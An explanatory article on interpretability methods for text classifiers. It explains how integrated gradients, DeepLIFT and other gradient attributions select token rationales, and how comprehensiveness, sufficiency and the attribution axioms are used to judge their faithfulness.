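# Token rationales from integrated gradients and other gradient attributions

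## What a token rationale is and how its faithfulness is scored

A token rationale is a short selection of words from a text, offered as the reason a language model produced a particular output. If a model labels a film review positive, for instance, the rationale might be the words "funny" and "charming". Gradient attributions are one family of methods for selecting a rationale. They measure how strongly the model's output responds to small changes in each token (a word or a piece of a word), condense that response into a score, and keep the tokens that score highest. Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, is among the most widely used of these methods.

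People want rationales mostly as evidence. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) gives the examples of a clinician who checks whether a diagnosis rests on medically relevant findings and a developer who traces a wrong prediction back to a feature the model should have ignored. Similarly, US law requires lenders to state the "principal reasons" for turning down a loan application. In all of these settings, a rationale that highlights the wrong words does harm even if it looks sensible.

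### From text to probability

Most of the research concerns text classifiers, models that assign a text one label from a fixed list. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, describe the usual design, which starts from a pretrained network such as BERT. A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, which has about 30,000 entries in the original BERT. Common words are usually single tokens, while a rare name like "Sanitas" becomes two. The model then looks up each token's embedding, a vector of numbers learned during training (768 in BERT), and adds numbers that encode the token's position. A stack of layers, twelve in BERT, mixes information between positions, so the vector at each position comes to depend on the whole text.

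The classifier takes the output vector of a special token at the front of every input and multiplies it by a matrix of learned weights to get one number per class. These numbers, called logits, can be any size, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. The probabilities lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, and the class with the highest probability is the prediction. In work on rationales, the classifier whose prediction needs explaining is called the task model.

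A toy sentiment model makes the arithmetic easy to follow. Its input has four tokens, and its logit for "positive" is simply the sum of what each token contributes: "funny" adds 3, "very" adds 0.5, "film" adds 0 and "dull" subtracts 1. The logit is therefore 2.5. With only two classes, one logit is enough (the other class's logit stays at 0), and softmax reduces to

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−logit)),

which gives a probability of 0.924 for "positive". Real classifiers do not add up their tokens like this. In a transformer, "very" would change what "funny" contributes, and "dull" might change both. But the toy has one great convenience, which is that the formula itself shows what every token did, so anyone can check an explanation against it.

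### What a gradient measures

A real network contains no such list of contributions. By its last layer, every vector already carries information from many tokens, so nobody can read a single word's share directly from it. The gradient is a local substitute, made up of the derivatives of the model's output with respect to each number in a token's embedding. Each derivative is the rate at which the output would change if that number moved slightly and everything else stayed fixed. If the derivative for one number is 2, raising that number by 0.01 raises the output by about 0.02.

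Li, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, adapted this idea from computer vision to language. Around a given embedding *e*, they approximate the class score S by a straight-line function,

S(e) ≈ w · e + b,

where *w* is the gradient. A large entry in *w* marks a coordinate to which the decision is sensitive. *Notes on Deep Learning for NLP* (2018) offers a plainer reading: the words that rank highest are the ones that need to change least to change the class score most.

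A gradient attribution takes one forward and one backward pass and about one line of code, as Bastings and Filippova (2020) point out in *The elephant in the interpretability room*. It uses backpropagation, the procedure that trains neural networks, which calculates derivatives from the output backwards. In training, backpropagation starts from the model's error, and the derivatives are used to adjust the weights. For an attribution, it starts from the score of the predicted class and runs back to the embeddings, leaving the weights unchanged. Bastings and Filippova also warn against confusing sensitivity, which is how much the output would change if the token changed, with saliency, which is how much the token as it stands contributed to this prediction. The plain gradient measures only sensitivity, and the more elaborate gradient methods exist largely to measure saliency.

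### From scores to a highlight

*UNIREX* (Chan, Sanjabi et al., 2022), a paper about training a task model and its explanations together, describes the general scheme. A rationale extractor takes the task model, the text and the predicted class, and returns an attribution score for each token. A heuristic rationale extractor computes these scores with a fixed formula that has no trained parameters. All gradient attributions are heuristic, and so are methods that delete tokens one by one and record the change in the output, which typically takes one forward pass per token. A learned extractor is itself a model, often a second transformer, and must be trained before its scores are useful.

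Heuristic extractors usually work post hoc on a finished task model, which they leave unchanged, so they cannot hurt its accuracy. However, they have no trainable parameters, so one cannot train the formula to give better rationales, although one can train the task model to suit the formula.

The top-k% rule turns the scores into a rationale by selecting the k per cent of tokens with the highest scores. For the toy model's four tokens, k = 25 selects "funny", and k = 50 selects "funny" and "very". Chan and colleagues mention other options, such as a score threshold or the best-scoring unbroken run of tokens, but use top-k% because it is the most common in the literature.

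### Convincing and faithful are different things

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish two properties that earlier papers often conflated. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the model's prediction. They give the example of a judge who sees a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge has good reason to rely on it and cannot tell that it misrepresents the model.

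They also describe an imaginary system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would do better at their task, because a sensible-looking highlight would tell them when to trust the model, but the highlighted tokens would have nothing to do with how the model decided. User success is therefore poor evidence of faithfulness. The worry extends to explanations that language models write about themselves. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cites studies in which people often found such explanations persuasive even when the prediction was wrong.

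Plausibility is fairly easy to measure when annotators have marked the words that justify the correct label, known as the gold rationale. Token F1 compares a selected rationale with the gold one by combining precision (the share of selected tokens that annotators also marked) and recall (the share of marked tokens that the rationale includes). The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) needs no single cut-off, because it covers all thresholds on the attribution scores. It is higher when an extractor ranks marked tokens above unmarked ones.

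Neither measure can establish faithfulness, and Jacovi and Goldberg advise against using human labels in any faithfulness test. Annotators mark the text that should matter for the right answer, but a model may get that answer from something else, such as a director's name that happened to appear with good reviews in its training data. If the model gets the answer wrong, a faithful rationale should point to whatever caused the error, and scoring it by overlap with the gold rationale would penalize it for doing so.

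### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

The alternative is to test a rationale on the model itself by deleting tokens and checking how the output changes. Li and colleagues ran an informal version of this test. Their simplest recurrent network correctly classified "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting" as very negative, but the gradients highlighted only the second clause. Given just "though the plot is interesting", the network confidently predicted positive. So the highlighted words could not have been the reason for the negative classification, and the network must have relied on the first clause.

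DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, turned such tests into standard scores. ERASER is a benchmark of seven English datasets in which annotators have marked rationales, covering tasks from film reviews to reports of clinical trials. The two ideas behind its faithfulness scores are older: *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) traces sufficiency to a 2016 paper by Lei and colleagues and comprehensiveness to one by Yu and colleagues from 2019. Write p(x) for the probability that the task model gives its predicted class on the full text x, and r for the rationale. Then

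comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without r)

sufficiency = p(x) − p(r alone).

Both scores use the probability of the class the model predicts on the full text. If that class is "positive", they use the probability of "positive" even when the model would label the shortened text differently. Comprehensiveness is how much that probability falls when the rationale is removed, so higher is better. Sufficiency is how much it falls when only the rationale is kept, so lower is better, despite the name.

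Suppose the rationale in the toy model is "funny". Removing it lowers the logit to −0.5 and the probability to 0.378, so comprehensiveness is 0.547. Keeping only "funny" raises the logit to 3 and the probability to 0.953, so sufficiency is −0.028 (both differences use the unrounded probabilities). Sufficiency is negative because keeping only "funny" also removes "dull", which had lowered the probability. Negative sufficiency also occurs in real systems. Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Disagreeing Rationales*, report scores as low as −0.036 for models that detect offensive language. Negative comprehensiveness, by contrast, is a bad sign, because it means the probability rose when the words that supposedly drove the decision were removed.

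The starting probability, p(x), also limits both scores. Comprehensiveness cannot exceed p(x), which is 0.924 for the toy model, and sufficiency cannot fall below p(x) − 1, which is −0.076. A less confident model has a lower maximum comprehensiveness, even if its explanations are equally good. Raw scores are therefore safest to compare between rationales for the same task model.

Two scores are used because a rationale can do well on one and badly on the other. Suppose a review contains both "funny" and "hilarious", and either word is enough to make the model answer "positive". The rationale "funny" then scores well on sufficiency but near zero on comprehensiveness, because "hilarious" remains after "funny" is deleted. DeYoung and colleagues note that human annotators, too, typically mark enough evidence to support a label but not all of it, so they collected fuller annotations for some of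 their datasets.

In the toy model, comprehensiveness and sufficiency always rank rationales in the same order, because both depend only on the summed contributions of the selected tokens and improve as that sum grows. The rankings can differ when tokens overlap or interact. Shanklin and colleagues prove that the two scores can rank the same two explanations of the same prediction in opposite orders. They take this as a sign that "faithful" doesn't specify whether the selected words were enough for the prediction or whether the prediction depended on them.

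Definitions also vary between papers. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) uses label changes instead of probabilities. Its comprehensiveness score is 1 if deleting the top tokens changes the predicted label and 0 otherwise, and its sufficiency score is 1 if the top tokens alone preserve the label. Higher is better for both, and "funny" would score 1 on each. These scores are not comparable with ERASER's, although they have the same names.

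DeYoung and colleagues call how to measure faithfulness an open question and present their scores as a starting point. One known weakness is that removing words can make a text unlike anything in the training data, so part of a fall in probability can come from the damage to the text. The scores are still widely used, and Muscato and colleagues describe ERASER's measures as the usual ones in explainable hate speech detection.

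### Averaging over several cut-offs

Both scores apply to a fixed set of tokens, but an attribution ranks tokens. ERASER offers two ways to score a ranking. One is to keep as many top-ranked tokens as the average human rationale in that dataset contains. This is simple, but the result depends on a single cut-off, and an extractor might score well at one length and badly at another.

The other, more widely used way is to repeat the measurement at several cut-offs and average the results. DeYoung and colleagues use the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of tokens. They call the average the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC, after a procedure from image classification in which researchers delete regions of a picture in order of importance and track how the output changes. Using percentages makes texts of very different lengths partly comparable. ERASER's documents average 4,761 tokens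 in one dataset and 16 in another, and the top 1 per cent of 16 tokens is less than one token, so an implementation has to round.

The toy model has only four tokens, so we illustrate the averaging with k = 25 and k = 50. At k = 25, the scores are those already worked out for "funny". At k = 50, the rationale is "funny" and "very", comprehensiveness is 0.655 and sufficiency is −0.047. Averaged over the two cut-offs, comprehensiveness is 0.601 and sufficiency is −0.037. A ranking that put "dull" first would score worse on both measures.

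For five cut-offs, ERASER's printed formula adds up six terms, starting from a bin numbered zero, and divides by six. If that bin is empty, its term adds nothing to comprehensiveness, and the result is five-sixths of the plain average. The ranking of the extractors stays the same, but anyone comparing figures from different papers should check which version each one used.

Chan and colleagues used the five cut-offs in their UNIREX experiments. One of these experiments replaces the integrated gradients scores with random scores, the gold rationales, or the inverse of the gold rationales, which ranks the tokens that annotators left unmarked first. The task model is BigBird-Base, a transformer that accepts up to 4,096 tokens. The five main datasets all come with gold rationales: SST and Movies (sentiment analysis), CoS-E (commonsense questions), MultiRC (reading comprehension) and e-SNLI (judging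 whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither). Their training sets range from 1,599 reviews in Movies to 549,309 sentence pairs in e-SNLI. Each reported faithfulness score is an average over three random seeds and the five cut-offs, k = 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50.

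## Computing the scores: gradient, gradient times input, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients

Integrated gradients, the main method in the UNIREX experiment, is the most elaborate of four formulas that use the same derivatives. Each formula takes an output of the task model, F(x), usually the logit or probability of the predicted class, and gives one score to every number xᵢ in the input. In a language model, those numbers are the coordinates of the token embeddings, so each token in BERT gets 768 scores, which pooling then reduces to one.

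A function of a single number is enough to tell the formulas apart. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x).

A rectified linear unit (ReLU), a common building block of neural networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into 0. The output f(x) in this example rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays at 1. If the real input is 2 and the reference input, the "empty" input used for comparison, is 0, the output rises from 0 at the reference to 1 at the real input. Only x has changed, so a reasonable score for x is 1.

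### The gradient and saturation

The simplest formula is the derivative itself, evaluated at the real input:

score of xᵢ = ∂F/∂xᵢ.

*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) traces the use of the gradient as an attribution score to a 2013 paper by Simonyan and colleagues, who drew "saliency maps" of the pixels to which an image classifier was most sensitive. Computing the gradient takes one backward pass. The score is a rate of change that holds only for very small changes in the input.

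The function f is flat at x = 2, so its gradient there is 0, even though moving x from its reference value to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1. This problem is called saturation. The input has already had its full effect, so a small change to it doesn't change the output.

Words can saturate a model too, as in the earlier review where either "funny" or "hilarious" is enough. Shrikumar and colleagues illustrate this with a small network, 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂), where x₁ and x₂ can stand for the two words (1 if present, 0 if not). When both words are present, both gradients are 0. Deleting either word alone doesn't change the output, so deletion has the same weakness. Probabilities also flatten out. In a two-class model, the derivative of the probability p with respect to the logit is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but only about 0.001 at p = 0.999.

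### Gradient times input

Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just a Black Box*, found that saliency maps improved a good deal if they multiplied each derivative by the input itself:

score of xᵢ = xᵢ · ∂F/∂xᵢ.

The cost is still one backward pass. The product has a meaning of its own, which comes from a first-order Taylor approximation, that is, from pretending that the slope at x holds all the way down to zero:

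F(x) − F(0) ≈ Σ xᵢ · ∂F/∂xᵢ.

Each term estimates how much the output would fall if xᵢ dropped to 0.

*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) gives an example of how much multiplying the gradient by the input can matter. A linear model predicts a person's capital in ten years as 1.05x₁ + 10x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the amounts put into two investments. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so the next dollar should go into the second investment. But if the person has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the products are $105,000 and $10,000, and most of the final capital comes from the first. Ancona and colleagues call the gradient a local attribution and the product a global one, which is close to Bastings and Filippova's distinction between sensitivity and saliency. A rationale normally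 needs the global kind, since it concerns words that are already in the text.

Multiplying by the input does not fix saturation, since the score in the running example is 2 × 0 = 0. It can also make scores jump. For ReLU(x − 10), gradient times input is 0 when x is just below 10. At x = 10.01 the output is only 0.01, but the score of x is 10.01 because the slope has changed from 0 to 1.

### DeepLIFT and the rescale rule

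The same group's DeepLIFT uses the actual difference between the real input and a reference input instead of infinitely small changes. The user has to choose the reference, which for text is often embeddings of all zeros. The scores must add up to the difference between the outputs for these two inputs, a requirement Shrikumar and colleagues call summation-to-delta.

To compute the scores, one runs the network on both inputs and records every intermediate value. For the running example, call the value that enters the ReLU *a* and the value that leaves it *h*:

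| Quantity | At the reference input | At the real input | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| a = 1 − x | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| h = ReLU(a) | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| f = 1 − h | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Next, each step of the network gets a multiplier, the finite counterpart of a derivative. For a linear step, the multiplier is the weight, which is −1 both from x to *a* and from *h* to f. For a step that passes one number through a nonlinear function such as ReLU, the rescale rule sets the multiplier to the difference in output divided by the difference in input. From *a* to *h*, this is −1 / −2 = 0.5. The ordinary derivative at that point is 0, because *a* = −1 lies on the flat side of the ReLU.

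DeepLIFT combines multipliers as the chain rule combines derivatives, multiplying them along each route from input to output and adding the products. This example has one route, with product −1 × 0.5 × −1 = 0.5. The score of x is this product times the difference in x, or 0.5 × 2 = 1. If the value entering a nonlinear step barely differs from its reference value, the division becomes unstable, so DeepLIFT uses the ordinary derivative instead of the multiplier. DeepLIFT also removes the jump in the score for ReLU(x − 10). With a reference of 0, the score at x = 10.01 is 0.01.

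Ancona and colleagues prove that the whole procedure amounts to ordinary backpropagation with one substitution:

score of xᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂ᵍF/∂xᵢ.

Here x′ is the reference input, and the small g means that the finite slope from the rescale rule replaces the derivative at every nonlinear function. DeepLIFT therefore needs two forward passes but only one backward pass. A second rule, RevealCancel, treats positive and negative contributions separately, but Ancona and colleagues include only the rescale rule in their comparison.

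If a method's scores must sum to a difference in output, they depend on which output is chosen. Shrikumar and colleagues consider a probability equal to the sigmoid (the two-class softmax) of x₁ + x₂, with reference values of 0. If x₁ = 100 and x₂ = 0, the probability rises from 0.5 to almost 1, and x₁ scores 0.5. If x₂ is also 100, each input scores only 0.25, although x₁ adds 100 to the logit in both cases. They advise explaining the logit instead. With several classes, they also subtract the average contribution across classes, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the softmax unchanged. The advice is sound, but comprehensiveness and sufficiency measure changes in probability, so they don't test logit scores on the quantity those scores explain.

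### Integrated gradients

Where DeepLIFT takes a finite slope at each step inside the network, integrated gradients leaves the network alone and averages its ordinary gradients along a straight line from the reference input to the real one:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

As α goes from 0 to 1, the point inside the brackets moves from x′ to x. In the running example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second half, so its average is 0.5 and the score is 0.5 × 2 = 1. The score is the part of the output difference that the method assigns to xᵢ, in the same units as the output.

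A computer can't evaluate the integral exactly for a real network, so Sundararajan and colleagues approximate it with m steps:

IGᵢ ≈ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · (1/m) · Σ ∂F(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′))/∂xᵢ, for k = 1, …, m.

With three steps, the sum uses the gradients at x = 2/3, 4/3 and 2, which are 1, 0 and 0. Their average is 1/3 and the score is 0.67, a third too low. With 21 steps it is 0.95. The score is always too low here because the formula samples each interval at the end nearer the real input, where f is flatter. Sampling the end nearer the reference would give 1.33 with three steps. In a notebook for a Stanford course, Potts (2022) samples that end with 50 steps and gets 1. Each step requires a backward pass, and Sundararajan and colleagues typically needed between 20 and 300 steps.

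Potts's notebook also includes a real-text example, in which a simple sentiment classifier misclassified the neutral sentence "No one goes unindicted here, which is probably for the best" as positive. Integrated gradients gave "best" a score of 0.43, and the next highest score, for the comma, was 0.045. Sundararajan and colleagues applied the method to a model that predicts what type of answer a question needs. Many scores matched rules a person might write, such as "how many" indicating a numeric answer, but the name "charles" pushed the model towards a yes/no answer.

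| Method | Score of xᵢ | Backward passes | What the score means | Score of x in the running example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | ∂F/∂xᵢ | 1 | Rate of change at the real input | 0 |
| Gradient times input | xᵢ · ∂F/∂xᵢ | 1 | Straight-line estimate of the effect of setting xᵢ to 0 | 0 |
| DeepLIFT (rescale rule) | (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂ᵍF/∂xᵢ | 1 | Share of the output difference, from finite slopes inside the network | 1 |
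| Integrated gradients | (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · average of ∂F/∂xᵢ from x′ to x | m | Share of the output difference, from gradients along a line | 1 (0.67 with m = 3) |

### The axioms

Sundararajan and colleagues chose their method using axioms, which are properties that any acceptable method ought to have. They did not rely on experiments because no test they could think of separated errors in the attribution from errors in the model or from problems caused by altering the input.

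Sensitivity requires that if the input and the reference differ in one feature and produce different outputs, that feature must have a non-zero score. The gradient and gradient times input both violate this on f. A companion axiom, which later papers call dummy, requires a score of zero for any feature the function doesn't depend on.

Implementation invariance requires identical scores for two networks that give the same output on every input, however differently they are built. Gradients satisfy it, since a derivative belongs to the function and not to the wiring. DeepLIFT does not. Sundararajan and colleagues compare

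ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)) and ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂)).

The two networks compute the same function, because the expressions inside the outer ReLU are equal if x₁ is at least 1, and both networks output 0 if x₁ is below 1. At x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, with a reference of zeros, the rescale rule gives attributions of 1.5 and −0.5 for the first network but 2 and −1 for the second. Integrated gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both. The rescale rule ranks the inputs in the same order for both networks here, so a top-k% rationale would be the same, but the same ranking isn't guaranteed in a larger network.

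Linearity requires that if a model's output is a·F + b·G, its scores are a times the scores for F plus b times the scores for G. Symmetry requires that two inputs get the same score if swapping them never changes the output and they have the same actual value and the same reference value.

Completeness, finally, requires the scores to add up to F(x) − F(x′). (It has nothing to do with comprehensiveness, despite the similar name.) For integrated gradients, this follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. Write φ(α) = F(x′ + α(x − x′)) for the output at each point of the line, so that φ(0) = F(x′) and φ(1) = F(x). By the chain rule,

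φ′(α) = Σ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ.

Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 gives φ(1) − φ(0) = F(x) − F(x′) on the left and the sum of the integrated gradients scores on the right. Completeness also implies sensitivity here. An input that equals its reference value has a score of zero because of the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ, so if only one input differs from its reference value, its score must equal the whole difference F(x) − F(x′).

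The original proof assumed only that F is continuous and has derivatives almost everywhere. *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* (Lerma and Lucas, 2021) points out that this isn't enough. Cantor's staircase is a continuous curve that rises from 0 to 1 although its slope is 0 almost everywhere, so integrating the slope gives 0. The paper repairs the proof by requiring that F's steepness be bounded, which is true of common networks, and that F have derivatives at almost every point of the line itself. The second condition fails for max(x₁, x₂) on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), because the partial derivatives don't exist where x₁ = x₂.

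Small changes to the method can also break completeness. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) shows that weighting some parts of the line more than others generally breaks it. In the running example, putting all the weight on the second half would give a score of 0.

DeepLIFT satisfies completeness as long as the network only adds numbers and passes them through nonlinear functions one at a time. Completeness can fail when the network multiplies values together. Ancona and colleagues give the example ReLU(x₁ − 1) · ReLU(x₂), which outputs 1 at x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1, and 0 at a reference of zeros. Their version of the rescale rule gives each input a score of 1, for a total of 2 instead of 1. Integrated gradients gives 0.75 and 0.25, while the 2016 version of DeepLIFT, which has a separate rule for products, gives 0.5 and 0.5. Both pairs sum to 1, so two methods can satisfy completeness and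 still divide the credit differently. Products matter for transformers because attention layers multiply computed weights by computed vectors. Layer normalisation brings further complications.

### What the uniqueness theorem proves

A path method accumulates gradients along a straight or curved path from the reference input to the real input. Integrated gradients uses the straight line. Sundararajan and colleagues argued that only path methods satisfy implementation invariance, linearity, completeness and dummy, and that only the straight-line method also preserves symmetry. The first claim relies on a 2004 theorem by the economist Eric Friedman about sharing the cost of a joint project. Economists already knew the straight-line method as Aumann–Shapley cost sharing.

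An example from Lerma and Lucas shows why symmetry favours a straight line. Let F = x₁ · x₂, with a path from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The score of x₁ is the area under the path, and the score of x₂ is the area above it. A straight line gives each input 1/2. The curve x₂ = x₁² gives them 1/3 and 2/3, which still add up to 1 but are unequal even though the inputs are interchangeable in F.

Both halves of the argument need extra assumptions. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) showed in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* that the cost-sharing theorem does not carry over to neural networks unchanged. The theorem assumes that extra demand never lowers the total cost and that nobody pays a negative share. Neural networks are not restricted in this way. In the toy sentiment model, for example, "dull" lowers the "positive" logit. Without the restriction, methods that use paths on which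 an input overshoots and doubles back also satisfy the four axioms, and the theorem does not cover them. Lundstrom and colleagues add an axiom called non-decreasing positivity, which requires that no score be negative if moving inputs from their reference values towards their real values never lowers the output. The methods that satisfy completeness, linearity, dummy and this axiom are exactly the averages over paths that never double back.

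Because averages are allowed, the Shapley value qualifies as well as integrated gradients. It switches inputs from reference to real value one at a time and averages over every possible order, and it also preserves symmetry. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledged this but noted that the computation required grows enormously with the number of inputs.

Lerma and Lucas observed that symmetry only constrains two inputs that have the same real value and the same reference value. In all other cases a path may bend, and they construct one that does, although they see no reason to use it. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, add affine scale invariance, which requires the scores to stay the same if someone converts an input from, say, Fahrenheit to Celsius. Among methods that use a single path without doubling back,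 only integrated gradients satisfies both this axiom and symmetry.

Their other results single out integrated gradients by how it divides credit in particular cases, without starting from paths. For x₁¹⁰⁰ · x₂, with both inputs at 2 and a reference of zeros, integrated gradients assigns 100/101 of the output to x₁, in proportion to the powers, while the Shapley value splits the output equally. Either division is defensible. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn think a single best attribution method is unlikely to exist, and Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude in their survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, that no method is free of assumptions.

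The corrected theorem shows that anyone who accepts a particular list of axioms must use integrated gradients. Some of these axioms matter little for text. Symmetry, for example, will rarely decide which words a rationale contains, because two coordinates of a trained embedding are unlikely ever to be exactly interchangeable. A path method that drops symmetry loses little else, since path methods in general keep the other original axioms, as *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) notes in proposing a curved alternative.

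### When the methods agree

In a linear model, F(x) = Σ aᵢxᵢ + b, gradient times input, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients all give aᵢxᵢ when the reference is all zeros. The derivative with respect to xᵢ is aᵢ everywhere, so its average along a line is also aᵢ, and there are no nonlinear steps for the rescale rule to change. Ancona and colleagues prove that the three methods agree and show that setting one input at a time to zero gives the same number. The plain gradient gives aᵢ instead, which is why it ranked the two investments the other way round.

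In the toy sentiment model from the previous section, all three methods recover each word's contribution to the logit exactly. The probability, however, is not linear in the inputs, which are 1 for a word that is present and 0 for one that is absent. It rises from 0.5 for the empty text to 0.924 for the full text, a difference of 0.424. For "funny", "very", "film" and "dull", DeepLIFT and integrated gradients both give 0.509, 0.085, 0 and −0.170, which add up to that difference. Gradient times input gives 0.210, 0.035, 0 and −0.070, which add up to only 0.175, because it uses the gradient at the full text, where the probability curve has flattened. All three methods still rank the words in the same order, so they would select the same rationale.

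The three methods also coincide for ReLU networks without added constants (biases). Scaling the input of such a network by a positive number scales its output by the same number, so the gradient is constant along the line from zero to the real input. The methods differed for f because of its constants.

DeepLIFT generally approximates integrated gradients in a single backward pass. Ancona and colleagues tested how good the approximation is on image and text models. For a thousand inputs per dataset, they set 100 random groups of features to zero and correlated the change in output with the sum of those features' scores. The two methods behaved almost identically in most of the tests. Two classifiers of film reviews both reached 87.3 per cent accuracy but gave different results. In the shallow network, each word contributed nearly independently of its context, and all the methods agreed. In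 the other, a recurrent network whose gates multiply signals together, DeepLIFT diverged from integrated gradients. How much the choice of formula matters thus depends on the model's internal structure and can't be inferred from its accuracy.

### Why good bookkeeping does not guarantee a good rationale

The axioms require that credit adds up, goes to inputs that had some effect and doesn't depend on irrelevant details of the network. They do not guarantee that the top-scoring tokens form a good rationale.

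Completeness fixes only the sum of the scores over all inputs, but a rationale is a subset of the inputs. Ancona and colleagues define a stricter property, sensitivity-n, under which the scores of any n inputs must add up to the change in output when those inputs are set to zero. They prove that the methods they study satisfy it for every n only if the model is linear, since one score per input can't represent how inputs interact.

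Suppose we add a third word, "charming", to the "funny" and "hilarious" network, and it independently adds 0.4 to the output, so that a review with all three words gets 1.4. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT both score "funny" at 0.5, "hilarious" at 0.5 and "charming" at 0.4, which correctly sum to 1.4. But deleting "funny", one of the two top words, doesn't change the output, while deleting "charming" lowers it by 0.4. Gradient times input scores the words 0, 0 and 0.4, so it ranks "charming" first and does better on comprehensiveness for a one-word rationale, even though it violates sensitivity. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT do better on sufficiency, because "funny" alone preserves an output of 1 and "charming" alone only 0.4.

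*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a method satisfying completeness and linearity can do no better than random guessing at telling how a model behaves near a given input, if the class of possible models is rich enough, as it is for neural networks of reasonable size. With a single input, completeness forces the score to equal F(x) − F(x′), whatever the function does between x′ and x. At x = 2, f has a score of 1 and a slope of 0. The function x/2 also has a score of 1, but its slope is 0.5. A function that rises from 0 to 2 and then falls back to 1 at x = 2, where it is still falling, has a score of 1 too, but its slope is negative, so the plain gradient distinguishes all three.

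The theorem is less damaging for token rationales than it sounds, because it covers the worst case over many possible models and concerns small changes to an input, whereas a rationale is usually a claim about words being present or absent. But Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures in experiments on eight datasets of tables and images, and their practical advice applies to text as well. They recommend deciding what question the explanation has to answer and then querying the model about it directly, which for text can mean deleting tokens and running the model again.

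## From scores to a rationale: reference input, steps, pooling and cut-off

Two people can apply integrated gradients to the same review and task model and still highlight different words, because the formula leaves several settings open.

### Which output to explain

The first setting is F, the model output whose gradient is taken. Chan and colleagues describe gradient methods in terms of the predicted class's probability, while *Real Images, Worse Judgments* (2026), a study of models that take both images and text as input, uses the logit of the next token to be generated. For the plain gradient of a two-class model, this choice cannot change the ranking of tokens, because the gradient of the probability is p(1 − p) times the gradient of the logit, and that factor is the same for every token.

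Integrated gradients averages over many points along the line. The factor is largest where the model is undecided, so explaining the probability gives those points the most weight, and the two rankings can differ as a result.

*A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) also tries attributing the training loss for the correct label, −log p. For a given class, this only rescales the plain gradient and flips its sign. The choice of class matters more, because the correct label and the predicted one differ whenever the model is wrong. *DBR* (2025), a training method that weakens a model's reliance on superficial cues, also attributes the correct label. That suits finding cues in labelled training data, but a rationale for a prediction has to use the predicted class.

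### What stands in for a missing word

The reference input should represent the absence of the words. A black image can serve this purpose for image models, but text has no obvious equivalent. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend embeddings of all zeros. No word has that embedding, but they treat it as the extreme case of unimportance because training tends to give unimportant words short vectors.

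BERT's pretraining hides words behind the mask token and trains the model to guess them, so the model learns to treat a mask as roughly "some word is here". *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses the mask token for a diffusion language model, which generates text by filling in masks, and points out that models trained to write from left to right have no learned token for a missing word. The unknown token, which replaces text that a tokenizer can't encode, also signals that a word is present.

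Padding tokens fill out short texts so that every text in a batch has the same length. *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2025) argues that models learn to treat them as uninformative because they appear regardless of a text's content. Enguehard (2023), in *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, argues that the padding embedding is untrained and could lie close to a real word. Enguehard's concern seems more serious, because models normally ignore padding only when an attention mask tells them to. The reference input puts padding in positions that the mask marks as real text, so the model processes it as a word.

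Real texts can serve as references too. *XU-RS* (2026) averages attributions over reference prompts from the training data, so the scores explain why the output differs from the output for a typical prompt.

Whichever reference input is used, Sundararajan and colleagues advise checking that the model's output on it is near zero. For a two-class model, this check works for the logit rather than the probability, because a neutral probability is 0.5. Sinha Roy and Kundu (2024), in *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients*, measured outputs of 0.05 for 25 mask tokens and 0.80 for 25 padding tokens, but about 1.4 for a single token of either kind. A reference with the same output as the text can, in the worst case, give every token a score of zero. This happens when the output is constant along the whole path between them, as *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) shows with a single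 ReLU.

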